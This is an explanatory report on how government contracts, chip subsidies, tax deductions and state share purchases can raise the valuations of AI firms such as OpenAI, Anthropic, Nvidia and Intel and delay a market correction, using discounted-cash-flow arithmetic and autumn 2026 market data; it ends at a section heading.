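# How government investment can hold up the valuations of AI firms and delay a market correction

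## How AI firms are priced, and what counts as propping up the price

Governments put money into artificial intelligence (AI) by buying AI services for their ministries and armed forces, subsidising chip factories and data centres, taking shares in technology firms, and lending to private projects or guaranteeing other lenders' loans to them. They mostly cite security, research or industrial strength as their reasons, and rarely share prices. But public money that reaches an AI firm also changes what investors will pay for that firm. If investors were already paying too much, the money may keep the price too high for longer and delay a fall.

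Investors disagree about whether AI firms are overpriced. Whether public support raises their prices is a separate question from whether the higher prices are wrong. A government contract can justifiably raise a firm's share price, because the firm will earn more. Telling a justified rise from an unjustified one requires some idea of how investors price firms.

### Value as future cash

A share is a claim on the cash a firm will have left for its owners after it has paid its costs and its investments. The firm's fundamental value is what it is worth on those expected future cash flows, discounted for time and risk. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require: at 10%, a promise of $110 next year is worth $100 now. Suppose the cash flow starts at C next year and grows at a steady rate g for ever, while investors require a return r. The value today is then C/(1+r) + C(1+g)/(1+r)²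 + C(1+g)²/(1+r)³ and so on. Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r), and as long as g is smaller than r the endless sum comes to something short:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Textbooks call this the Gordon growth formula, after the economist Myron Gordon. If a firm is expected to have $10 billion for its owners next year, with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, it is worth $10 billion divided by 0.05, or $200 billion. If investors expect growth of 6% instead, the value rises to $250 billion, and at 7% it rises to $333 billion. If they still expect 5% growth but require an 11% return, it falls to $167 billion. Next year's cash is the same in every case. The value changes because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate changes, and the narrower that gap is, the more a small change in either rate moves the value.

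Investors usually set the discount rate by adding a risk premium to the yield on government bonds. The ten-year US Treasury yield was 5.08% on 2 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), so a 10% discount rate would mean a premium of about five points. The Associated Press, in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), described interest rates and company profits as the two big levers on share prices, and both appear in the formula.

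No leading AI developer (a company that trains leading AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) fits the steady-growth formula yet. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, a rate too high to use in a formula that assumes growth continues forever. Analysts instead forecast cash flows year by year until growth settles down, then apply the formula to all later years. When profits are far off, nearly all of a firm's value comes from those later years. For example, a firm might pay its owners nothing for ten years, $100 billion in the eleventh, and 4% more each year after that. It would be worth about $643 billion today at a 10% discount rate, but about $503 billion, or 22% less, at 11%. The same rise in the discount rate would take only 14% off the value of a firm with the same growth rate that already pays its owners.

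### Overvaluation, bubbles and corrections

The market price can differ from fundamental value. Economists often write the possibility as an extra term:

price = fundamental value + bubble

The bubble term pays no cash, so an investor who pays for it can recover that money only by selling to someone who will pay at least as much for it.

Overvaluation is any market price above fundamental value, and it does not require a bubble. Investors who forecast 7% growth where the evidence supports only 5% will pay $333 billion for the $200 billion firm above. This is an honest mistake about future cash flows, and the price should fall as results come in. A bubble is overvaluation that persists because buyers expect to resell at a still higher price, even though they may know the current price is high. No one can directly observe how much of a price reflects fundamental value, mistaken forecasts or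 expected resale gains, so even statistical tests for bubbles have to infer it.

"Correction" has two meanings. In economic arguments, it means the return of prices towards fundamental value. In market reports, it means a fall of 10% or more from a recent peak, while a fall of at least 20% is called a "bear market", as ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) explains. A 10% fall might leave prices still far too high, or take them below what the firms are worth. Calling the second kind a "10% correction" avoids most of the confusion.

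### What investors pay, and for what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a private company whose valuation shows how little evidence can lie behind a very large number. In early November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). It had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The buyers included the Japanese group SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor with state backing. The headline figure for such a round is normally the post-money valuation, which is the price per share in the round multiplied by all the firm's shares, including the new ones. Investors who put in less than 1% of the total therefore set the price for the whole company. Anyone who thought that price was too high could not sell shares on a stock exchange and had no practical way to bet against it.

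OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, so its $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times revenue. Under the formula, with a 10% discount rate and 5% growth, that valuation requires $62.5 billion of cash for the owners next year, which is more than the company's entire revenue before any costs. Buyers at that price are therefore paying for cash from much later years, which they can only guess at, and modest news about growth can change that guess a lot. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put the November figure roughly level with two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter. The Associated Press reported that news of the shortfall helped turn a 15% gain in SoftBank's shares into a 7% loss within one Tokyo session.

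A stock exchange listing brings in many more buyers and sellers, but they may still disagree about what a company is worth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The next day the shares fell another 9% (Sinkewicz, *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge*, 2026).

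Even the closing value is uncertain. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a total about $450 billion lower than ABC's $1.75 trillion, though both use a share price of $97. The two outlets most likely counted different shares. At that price, ABC's total implies about 18 billion shares and Bhuiyan's about 13.4 billion, and some counts leave out shares that staff and investors have a right to but do not yet hold.

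Tangermann put Anthropic's 2025 loss at $42 billion. An accounting loss can include non-cash items, so it is a poor guide to how fast the company spends money. It does show that the valuation rests on profits Anthropic has yet to make.

Nvidia is in a different position because it sells the chips that the others buy. Its value reached a record of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). ABC News put it at $3.6 trillion by 19 November, and the shares fell about 14% the following day. Nvidia does not have to wait ten years for customers, but its future sales depend on those customers continuing to spend, and it has supplied some of the cash that companies across the industry have used to grow.

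Much of the spending comes from a few very large companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up their planned capital expenditure for 2026, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is as much as $828 billion. All except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on such assets than their operations brought in. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year, and investors valued it at $3.8 trillion in mid-November.

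*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the same companies without SpaceX. Their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The owner of a railway or a fibre-optic cable can wait a decade or two for traffic, but the owner of a server that lasts six years has to recover its cost in that time or buy another to keep waiting.

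### The fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a US index heavy with technology shares, reached its record on 6 October, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, it closed 11.9% below that record, which put it in a 10% correction. The broader S&P 500 also entered a correction on 20 November, when it and the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed more than 10% below their records, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. AI companies had driven the year's gains and were now causing the slide, the Associated Press noted in *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Prices then partly recovered, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that they rose again on 1 December. AI shares fell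 again on 4 December, which helped erase the market's gain for that week, the Associated Press reported.

| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | record came in the same month | record, about 27,600 (worked back from the 5 November figures) |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | 24,315 |
| 20 November | down 3.7% on the day | below its level at the start of the year |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 24,800.05 |
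| 2 December | 7,401.26 | 24,689.01 |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 24,186.78 |

On 4 December the Nasdaq was still about 12% below its record. Some smaller firms fell much further. CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power and often borrow heavily to build it), each lost at least half its market value in the month after 6 October.

### Are the prices too high?

Whether any of this was a correction in the economist's sense depends on what the firms are worth. The case for a high value starts with growth. Anthropic multiplied its revenue in a single year, OpenAI grew from a research laboratory into a company with $50 billion of annualised sales, and customers are paying because the systems do useful work. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's management telling investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The forecast is weak evidence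 because it comes from the seller, though Amazon is backing it with its own cash. After the November falls, ABC News quoted the financial analyst Dan Ives, who saw panic but no "red flag moment" for the technology or the market.

David Trainer, head of the investment research firm New Constructs, told the same outlet, "The bubble is popping and it has much further to go." Doubters like Trainer point to the industry's heavy investment and uncertain returns. More of the money now comes from selling bonds, just as interest rates are rising. A few technology companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that a disappointment would affect even people who never chose to bet on AI. "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia," the economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez.

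The two camps disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that AI would surely transform the world in the long run, but that this did not make every AI share's price appropriate. The argument is hard to settle because the formula is so sensitive to assumptions about long-run growth. Two analysts can accept every published revenue figure, differ by two percentage points on long-run growth, and value the same firm at $200 billion and $333 billion, and a 12% fall in an index does not show which of them was right.

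### Four routes from public action to a price

Governments can affect every quantity in this calculation, most directly cash flow. A public contract, a grant or a tax break leaves more money for the owners. If it raises the firm's annual cash flow from $10 billion to $11 billion, and the extra $1 billion grows along with the rest, the firm's fundamental value rises from $200 billion to $220 billion, and the higher price is justified. But if a contract brings in a flat $1 billion a year and ends after five years, it is worth only about $3.8 billion. Investors who treat it as permanent and growing will still add $20 billion to the price, and about $16 billion of that is overvaluation.

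When a government or a fund it controls buys a firm's existing shares, it can raise the share price without changing the firm's cash flows. The purchase adds demand, and the price may have to rise before enough holders agree to sell. The effect can be larger in a private funding round, because a small purchase helps set the valuation of the entire company.

The cost of debt affects a firm's value through the firm's discount rate, which is an average of the return shareholders require and the interest lenders charge. Ignoring taxes, if the $200 billion firm gets half its funding from loans and a public guarantee cuts the interest on them by two percentage points, its overall rate falls from 10% to 9% and its value rises to $250 billion. The guarantee shifts part of the risk to taxpayers rather than removing it.

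The remaining route is the expectation of a rescue, which can raise a firm's valuation before the government spends anything. Suppose investors see an 80% chance that a firm will be worth $200 billion and a 20% chance that it will fail and be worth nothing. Its expected value is $160 billion. If investors come to believe that the government would step in after a failure and leave shareholders with $100 billion, the expected value rises to $180 billion. Economists call this unwritten expectation an implicit guarantee.

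A market-propping intervention is a public act that keeps asset prices higher than private buyers alone would, whether or not that is its purpose. A chip subsidy adds the same amount to a firm's cash flow whether a legislature passes it for national security or to please shareholders. A policy meant to support the market may also fail to do so, because investors may ignore the announcement or may have already priced it in. Public action can also push prices down, as when a central bank raises interest rates, which investors in early December overwhelmingly expected the US Federal Reserve to do within days. The effect of any one policy is the difference between the actual price and the price that private buyers would have set without it, which nobody ever observes.

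## How public contracts, grants and tax breaks raise valuations

Public contracts, grants and tax breaks raise a firm's value by increasing its cash flow. The announced sum is often much larger than the gain to the firm's owners, and investors who base their valuation on that sum instead of the gain will pay too much.

### Public purchases

A US defence contract goes through several stages before it produces profit. Congress gives a department money to spend. The department signs an award, often with a ceiling on what it may pay. Headlines report the ceiling because it is known first. The department then obligates, or legally commits, a particular sum and pays as the supplier delivers. Those payments are the supplier's revenue, and its owners get only what remains after costs and investment.

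In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, still lists only $2.0 million of obligations as of 31 March 2026, or 1% of the ceiling. A smaller OpenAI deal with US Cyber Command was worth $3.5 million, all of it obligated (HigherGov, *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*).

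The database may be incomplete. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, including an agreement covering OpenAI's work on classified networks.

Contract ceilings also far exceed commitments across the whole government. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) identified 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that mention AI in their descriptions. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8%. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value, and large established vendors held most of it. *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* (Host, 2025) put the ten largest defence AI awards of a single fiscal year at $38.3 billion, more than five times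 the amount that Denford and colleagues found agencies had obligated over two and a half years.

Even the firmer figures depend on what counts as AI. Denford and colleagues' previous review, covering January 2022 to September 2023, found $675 million of obligations. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counted $5.6 billion over three fiscal years overlapping that period. A keyword search misses AI tools bought under a general logistics contract and picks up contracts in which AI is a minor part.

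Civilian agencies buy on different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates for the whole federal government, agreed a 27-month offer with OpenAI that is due to start on 1 October 2026. It gives agencies a 50% discount on usage of ChatGPT models with no minimum order or spending commitment, so it could bring OpenAI a lot of revenue or almost none.

The European Commission announced the European Union's InvestAI programme in February 2025 with a target of €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing sites. The €200 billion included private money that the Commission hoped to attract, so it is an even poorer guide to a supplier's revenue than a contract ceiling is.

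### From a contract to a share price

Suppose investors value a firm at 20 times its yearly revenue, and it wins a government contract worth $500 million a year. If they apply the same multiple to the new revenue, they add $10 billion to the firm's value. But if the contract lasts three years and the firm keeps 30% of the revenue as cash, its owners receive $150 million a year, or $450 million in total. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth about $373 million today, so investors have overvalued the contract by more than $9.6 billion.

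Renewals would close only part of the gap. If the government renewed the contract forever and paid 5% more each year, the contract would be worth $150 million divided by 0.05, or $3 billion, under the steady-growth formula. For it to be worth $10 billion, the payments would have to grow by 8.5% a year forever.

The multiple is sometimes justified, though. Investors pay 20 times revenue because they expect growth, and a defence contract can be evidence of it. Banks and hospitals may take the contract as a sign that the product meets demanding security standards. In that case, most of the $10 billion reflects expected sales to other customers, and the valuation should fall if those sales do not happen.

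Even the careless method adds little to the valuations of the largest developers. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI the full $200 million in one year, and investors applied the company's multiple of 25 times revenue, the contract would add $5 billion, or 0.4%, to its valuation. The Pentagon has actually obligated $2 million, which would add $50 million, or 0.004%, at the same multiple.

Anthropic's experience is also evidence against the idea that public contracts support the leading valuations. In February 2026 a dispute with the Pentagon ended in the apparent cancellation of the company's contracts across the federal government, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Less than nine months later it still completed its record share offering. The dispute may have hurt the company, but investors plainly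 did not think its value depended on federal customers. The dispute also showed that a government can stop buying for reasons unrelated to the product, which is a reason to discount public revenue more heavily than if governments were steady customers.

### Is the government just another customer?

A ministry that buys AI software to do useful work is an ordinary customer, just as a bank would be, and the seller's higher value reflects real earnings. This is a good reason not to treat all public spending as artificial support, and it applies to most of the purchases above.

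One way to tell a purchase from a subsidy is to ask whether the government would buy the same amount at the same price if it did not care about the seller's valuation. The GSA agreement passes this test easily because agencies pay half price and only for what they use. GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, so any support there comes from the sellers. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also looks like the conduct of a buyer with its own demands, since a government trying to protect AI valuations would probably not have expelled one of the leading developers.

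Motives are rarely public, so the test must rely on indirect signs. It would be suspicious if an agency paid more than private customers do, bought far more licences than its staff used, or renewed a service that had failed. Contracts awarded without competition also deserve scrutiny. Denford and colleagues found a significant number of them and suggested that officials thought only one firm could do the work. That may be right, but without a rival bid it is hard to tell whether the price was fair.

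If the government pays only for what it needs and investors overreact to the purchase, the overvaluation comes from their forecasts.

### Grants and the chip credit

Subsidies for chip plants are larger, but they mostly go to different companies. The main US law is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) describes it as $280 billion of financing, about a fifth of it in grants. The grants, about $56 billion, are a better guide to direct support for chip makers than the total, because most of the rest was research budgets that Congress authorised but still had to fund.

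A grant that comes with costs raises the recipient's value by less than the grant's face amount. Suppose a company receives $1 billion to build a plant in the United States, where building and running it will cost $800 million more than abroad. The company's owners gain $200 million. Investors should also count a grant only once, since they have no reason to expect another every year.

Chip subsidies go to firms that own chip plants, such as Intel, whose grants the government later converted into shares. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so it benefits only if the subsidies eventually give it cheaper or more reliable supply. Any benefit to AI developers is even less direct.

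The same law created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit now worth 35% of the cost of a qualifying chip plant. A company that builds such a plant for $10 billion can subtract $3.5 billion from its tax bill. If it owes too little tax, it can take the credit as a cash payment, so the many companies in the industry that lose money can also benefit.

OpenAI asked the government to extend this credit to AI data centres, the production of AI servers and electrical grid components such as transformers. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He argued that the change would "lower the effective cost of capital" and bring in private money. More broadly, he argued that the United States was short of electricity and equipment. Buyers often waited more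 than two years for critical parts, and China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, against 51 in the United States. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) made the request widely known on 7 November, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly repeated it the same day, according to a Reuters story carried by DZRH News (2025).

The extension would have been worth far more than any contract. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI spending in the United States to approach $600 billion in 2026. If all of it qualified, a 35% credit would cost the Treasury $210 billion a year. Faler's figures for the fall in corporate tax payments imply that companies still paid about $288 billion, so the credit could have offset nearly three-quarters of that amount. Much of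 the spending would probably not qualify, but if only a third did, the credit would still cost $70 billion a year.

Neither the White House nor Congress appears to have acted on the request. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee objected that Congress had created the credit to bring chip supply chains back to the United States, and that OpenAI wanted to repurpose it for data centres. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have since proposed denying certain AI data centres a tax break they already have, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours full deductions for investment.

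### Deducting equipment at once

That tax break lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of spreading the deduction over several years as is normally required. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made it permanent. Under the earlier rules, the share a company could deduct immediately was 40% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and was due to fall to zero in 2027, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America’s Economic Growth* (2025).

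The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that computers count as five-year property in the tax code. Business buildings generally count as 39-year property and do not qualify for the immediate deduction. A company can therefore immediately deduct the cost of a data centre's servers, but not the cost of its outer shell.

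Take a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips and pays tax at 21%. If it deducts the whole cost at once, it saves $2.1 billion in tax now. If it spreads the deduction evenly over five year-ends, it saves $420 million each time. That also adds up to $2.1 billion, but the money comes later. At a 10% discount rate the five savings are worth

$420 million × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) ≈ $1.59 billion

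The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $0.5 billion more, or 5% of the price of the chips. It works like an interest-free loan from the Treasury, and its value depends on what the company would otherwise pay for the money. At a 5% discount rate, the gain is $0.28 billion. Real depreciation schedules allow larger deductions in the early years than the even spread assumed here, so the true gain is somewhat smaller.

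A company that buys $10 billion of chips this year and 5% more each year for ever gains about $11 billion in value from the deduction, at a 10% discount rate. If all of Microsoft's planned $170 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 were US equipment, the deduction on that year's spending would be worth about $8.6 billion, or 0.2% of the company's market value in mid-November. If the spending grew by 5% a year for ever, the gain would be $190 billion, or 5%. That is a generous upper estimate, because Microsoft also builds abroad and buys land and buildings.

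An investor who looks only at this year's cash can badly overvalue the company. If they assume the $2.1 billion saving on the first batch of chips will recur every year, starting next year and growing at 5% annually, they will add $42 billion to the company's value.

### What the deduction costs the Treasury

The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the full deduction would cost $362.7 billion across all industries in 2025–2034. According to its letter, technology firms claimed 20.5% of such deductions by ordinary corporations in 2022. At that share, they would account for about $74 billion of the ten-year cost. Their share is probably larger now, since the 2022 data predate most of the AI building boom. The total cost is also likely to be higher than estimated, because Faler reports that business investment in the second quarter of 2026 was $178 billion above the official forecast.

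Corporate tax receipts have fallen quickly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) put the drop at $28 billion for October to December and attributed it to larger deductions for investment. The drop reached $58 billion by the end of April, according to the *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), and $96 billion, or 25%, by September. AI is not the only cause. Faler points out that many companies had finished paying a one-off charge on foreign profits from 2017, and that tariff payments and refunds also made the figures harder to interpret.

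Much of the lost revenue should come back. The Tax Foundation argues that the law changed the timing of deductions without destroying the tax base. This is right about the deduction, but some companies have also received other relief, such as the research credit, which reduces the tax bill outright instead of postponing it. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) describes how senators questioned Meta's use of this credit for AI data centres. Meta answered that the facilities require real experimentation.

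The total value of tax breaks for AI firms is not public. Companies tied to the data-centre build-out received $83 billion in tax breaks in 2025, nearly half of what all companies received, according to *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year* (Groz, 2026). That figure covers all of those companies' business, not just AI. In September 2026, Senate Democrats asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much the law had cut their AI-related tax bills (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*).

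The tax break's effect on valuations also depends on whether it leads to more building. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group, told Faler that the idea that it does "doesn't pass the laugh test", because companies are already racing to build AI for profit. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* finds that immediate deductions do increase investment, particularly among small firms and those short of cash. That suggests a weaker effect on Microsoft than on a neocloud, though a neocloud without taxable profits cannot use the deduction straight away. If Gardner is right, the benefit is mostly a windfall for shareholders of the large builders. If the deduction does lead to more building, Nvidia and other suppliers also gain from higher sales.

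### Public money against private money

| Support | Headline figure | Firmer figure | Private scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion potential value | $7.2 billion obligated | $2.52 trillion of world AI spending forecast for 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award | $200 million ceiling | $2.0 million obligated by March 2026 | about $50 billion of annualised OpenAI revenue |
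| Immediate deduction of $10 billion of chips | $2.1 billion less tax now | about $0.5 billion gain | $10 billion purchase |
| Chip credit, if extended to all US AI spending | $210 billion a year | no extension known | almost $600 billion of US AI spending in 2026 |

No reliable figure exists for the share of AI developers' revenue that comes from governments. Some of the spending is classified, and agencies can buy ChatGPT through resellers and cloud marketplaces, so a public purchase may appear in the developer's accounts as a sale to another company. Federal AI obligations still give a rough limit. They averaged about $2.8 billion a year in the period that Denford and colleagues studied. Even if all of it had gone to OpenAI, it would equal less than 6% of the company's annualised revenue.

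The public share of data-centre investment is also uncertain. If the immediate deduction is worth about 5% of the cost of equipment, and all $600 billion of US spending qualified, firms would gain about $30 billion on one year's purchases. State and local tax exemptions would add to this, but there is no complete count of them, and there are no comparable figures for other countries.

Public purchases are far too small to hold up the AI sector, although they can make a large difference to a contractor that depends on them. The tax deduction benefits the companies that matter most to the market, but even the generous estimate of its effect on Microsoft's valuation is less than half the size of the Nasdaq's 12% fall from its record. An extended chip credit might have been large enough to support the whole sector.

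The deduction may help companies more by giving them cash sooner than through its lasting value. The largest builders have little free cash flow left, and postponing billions in tax lets them keep buying chips with less borrowing. Their orders support the valuations of Nvidia and other suppliers. But this help depends on continued spending. When a company cuts its purchases, it has few new deductions and has already used the ones for its older equipment, so its tax bill rises as the boom is slowing.

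## How government share purchases set prices

A government share purchase can change a firm's market value in a day without changing its cash flows, because investors value all of a firm's shares at the price of the last ones sold. A tax break, by contrast, has to show up in the firm's accounts before it changes that value.

Suppose a state fund pays $1 billion for 1% of a private AI company. The post-money valuation is $1 billion divided by 0.01, or $100 billion. Suppose the best private bidder would have invested the same $1 billion only at a valuation of $60 billion, for 1.67% of the company. The state fund has then added $40 billion to the company's value on paper. At the private bidder's price, the fund's 1% is worth $0.6 billion, so the fund overpaid by $0.4 billion, and each dollar of overpayment raised the valuation by $100. With a 0.5% stake, each dollar would have raised it by $200.

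The other 99% of the shares did not change hands, and their owners probably could not have sold them all at that price. The calculation also treats every share as identical, although new investors in private companies often get the right to take their money out before anyone else, which makes their shares worth more than ordinary ones. Even so, a venture fund that owns 10% of the company can report a holding worth $10 billion instead of $6 billion, and the next investors will start bargaining from $100 billion.

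The private bidder may have been wrong. A state fund can wait longer than a venture fund, which usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years. The $40 billion valuation depends on one buyer, but it is too high only if the lower bid was closer to what the company is worth.

### Where the money goes

The effect on the company depends on whether the state buys new shares from it or existing shares from its owners. If a company worth $59 billion issues new shares to the fund for $1 billion in cash, it is then worth $60 billion. The earlier owners hold 99% of that, or $59.4 billion, so they have gained $0.4 billion at the fund's expense.

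If the fund buys existing shares from an early investor, that investor gets the money and the company is still worth $59 billion. The headline valuation is the same $100 billion, but the company gets no new money to spend on staff or chips.

A company can also donate shares to the state. No cash changes hands and the deal sets no price, so anyone valuing the gift has to use the price from another trade. Donating 1% leaves the existing shareholders about $0.59 billion poorer, unless the company gets something in return, such as friendlier treatment.

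### The Intel deal

In the best-known US purchase, the government bought shares in the chipmaker Intel with money it had already promised the company. Intel announced on 22 August 2025 that the government would invest $8.9 billion in 433.3 million new shares, at $20.47 each. About $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that the government had not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme under which Intel makes chips for the Defense Department. The government also dropped its rights to claw back, or share in the profits from, $2.2 billion of earlier grants.

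Intel described the government's stake as 9.9%. Its later quarterly report shows an average of 4.37 billion shares in the quarter before the deal, so the new shares equaled 9.9% of the total before they were issued and about 9% of the total afterward.

On the day of the deal, President Trump valued the government's shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, which made the discount about $2 billion. Selling shares below the market price normally makes a company's other shares worth a little less. If investors had already fully counted on the promised money, the deal brought Intel almost nothing new, and issuing 10% more shares should have cut the price from $25 to about $22.70. If they had expected none of the money, the price should still have fallen to about $24.60. Early payment and looser conditions were also worth something, and early reports of the talks may already have moved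 the $25 price, but the terms alone cannot explain a large rise.

The government agreed to be a passive shareholder in Intel. It has no board seat and, with limited exceptions, votes as the board recommends. It also received a warrant, which is the right to buy about 241 million more shares later at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which runs its chip plants, drops below 51%. That business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Some shareholders might want Intel to get rid of it, but the warrant makes that more expensive.

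Intel had not received all the money by 27 June 2026. It still had 143 million of the government's shares set aside in escrow, to release as payments for Secure Enclave arrived. At $20.47 each, these shares correspond to about $2.9 billion.

### What the board papers show

Documents from a shareholder lawsuit, first reported by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), suggest that Intel had little freedom to refuse the deal. Earlier that August, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China, and the two then met in the Oval Office. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, later warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary the directors received, Shapiro accepted that they could say no but told Intel that rejection would have consequences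 he could not predict. The minutes record that the board found the proposed economic terms unattractive in their current form, but it approved the deal two days later.

Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that the board was also told to weigh "having a friend in this administration", including how the government could help Intel with customers.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, filed the case in Delaware in April 2026 and accuses the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. The full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request, so outsiders have only extracts to judge from.

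A price agreed under this kind of pressure is poor evidence of what Intel was worth. The remark about customers may matter more to investors than the threat, because if the government steers orders to Intel, the company's future cash flows would rise and justify part of a higher share price. Companies that would have preferred another supplier may bear the cost.

### Why did Intel's shares rise?

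By early October 2025 Intel's shares had passed $37. The government's holding was worth $61 billion at its peak in 2026 and about $41 billion in late October, according to *43项涉股交易、约300亿美元支出，特朗普政府投资回报率如何？* (后, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Those figures imply about $141 and $95 a share. Even after the fall, the government had a paper gain of $32 billion on shares that cost it $8.9 billion.

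Mark Malek of Siebert Financial, which owns Intel shares, credits the government's investment with turning the stock around. He told Fortune that the investment was also helping to sustain the share price, and that his firm had not bought more shares because a court might undo the deal (*Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*, 2026).

Intel's business also improved. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $16.1 billion, and revenue from data-centre and AI products rose 59%. It made an operating profit of $1.8 billion, compared with a loss of $3.2 billion a year earlier. Investors were also buying chip shares generally because of AI spending, and Intel probably benefited from that.

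The government's help is hard to separate from Intel's better results. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share and to develop products with it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no involvement in the partnership, but some analysts wondered whether Nvidia was trying to please the White House. Intel's shares peaked in June 2026, after Trump said that Apple would work with Intel on chips. Orders from Apple would add to Intel's revenue whether or not the government helped arrange them.

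The rise in Intel's share price caused a loss in its accounts. Intel owes the government the escrowed shares at a price fixed in 2025, so the recorded cost of that obligation grows as the market price rises. In the second quarter, Intel booked a $12.5 billion loss on these shares and reported a net loss of $11 billion. A reader who saw only the net loss would think the company was in serious trouble, but Intel paid out no cash for the shares.

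### The rest of the US portfolio

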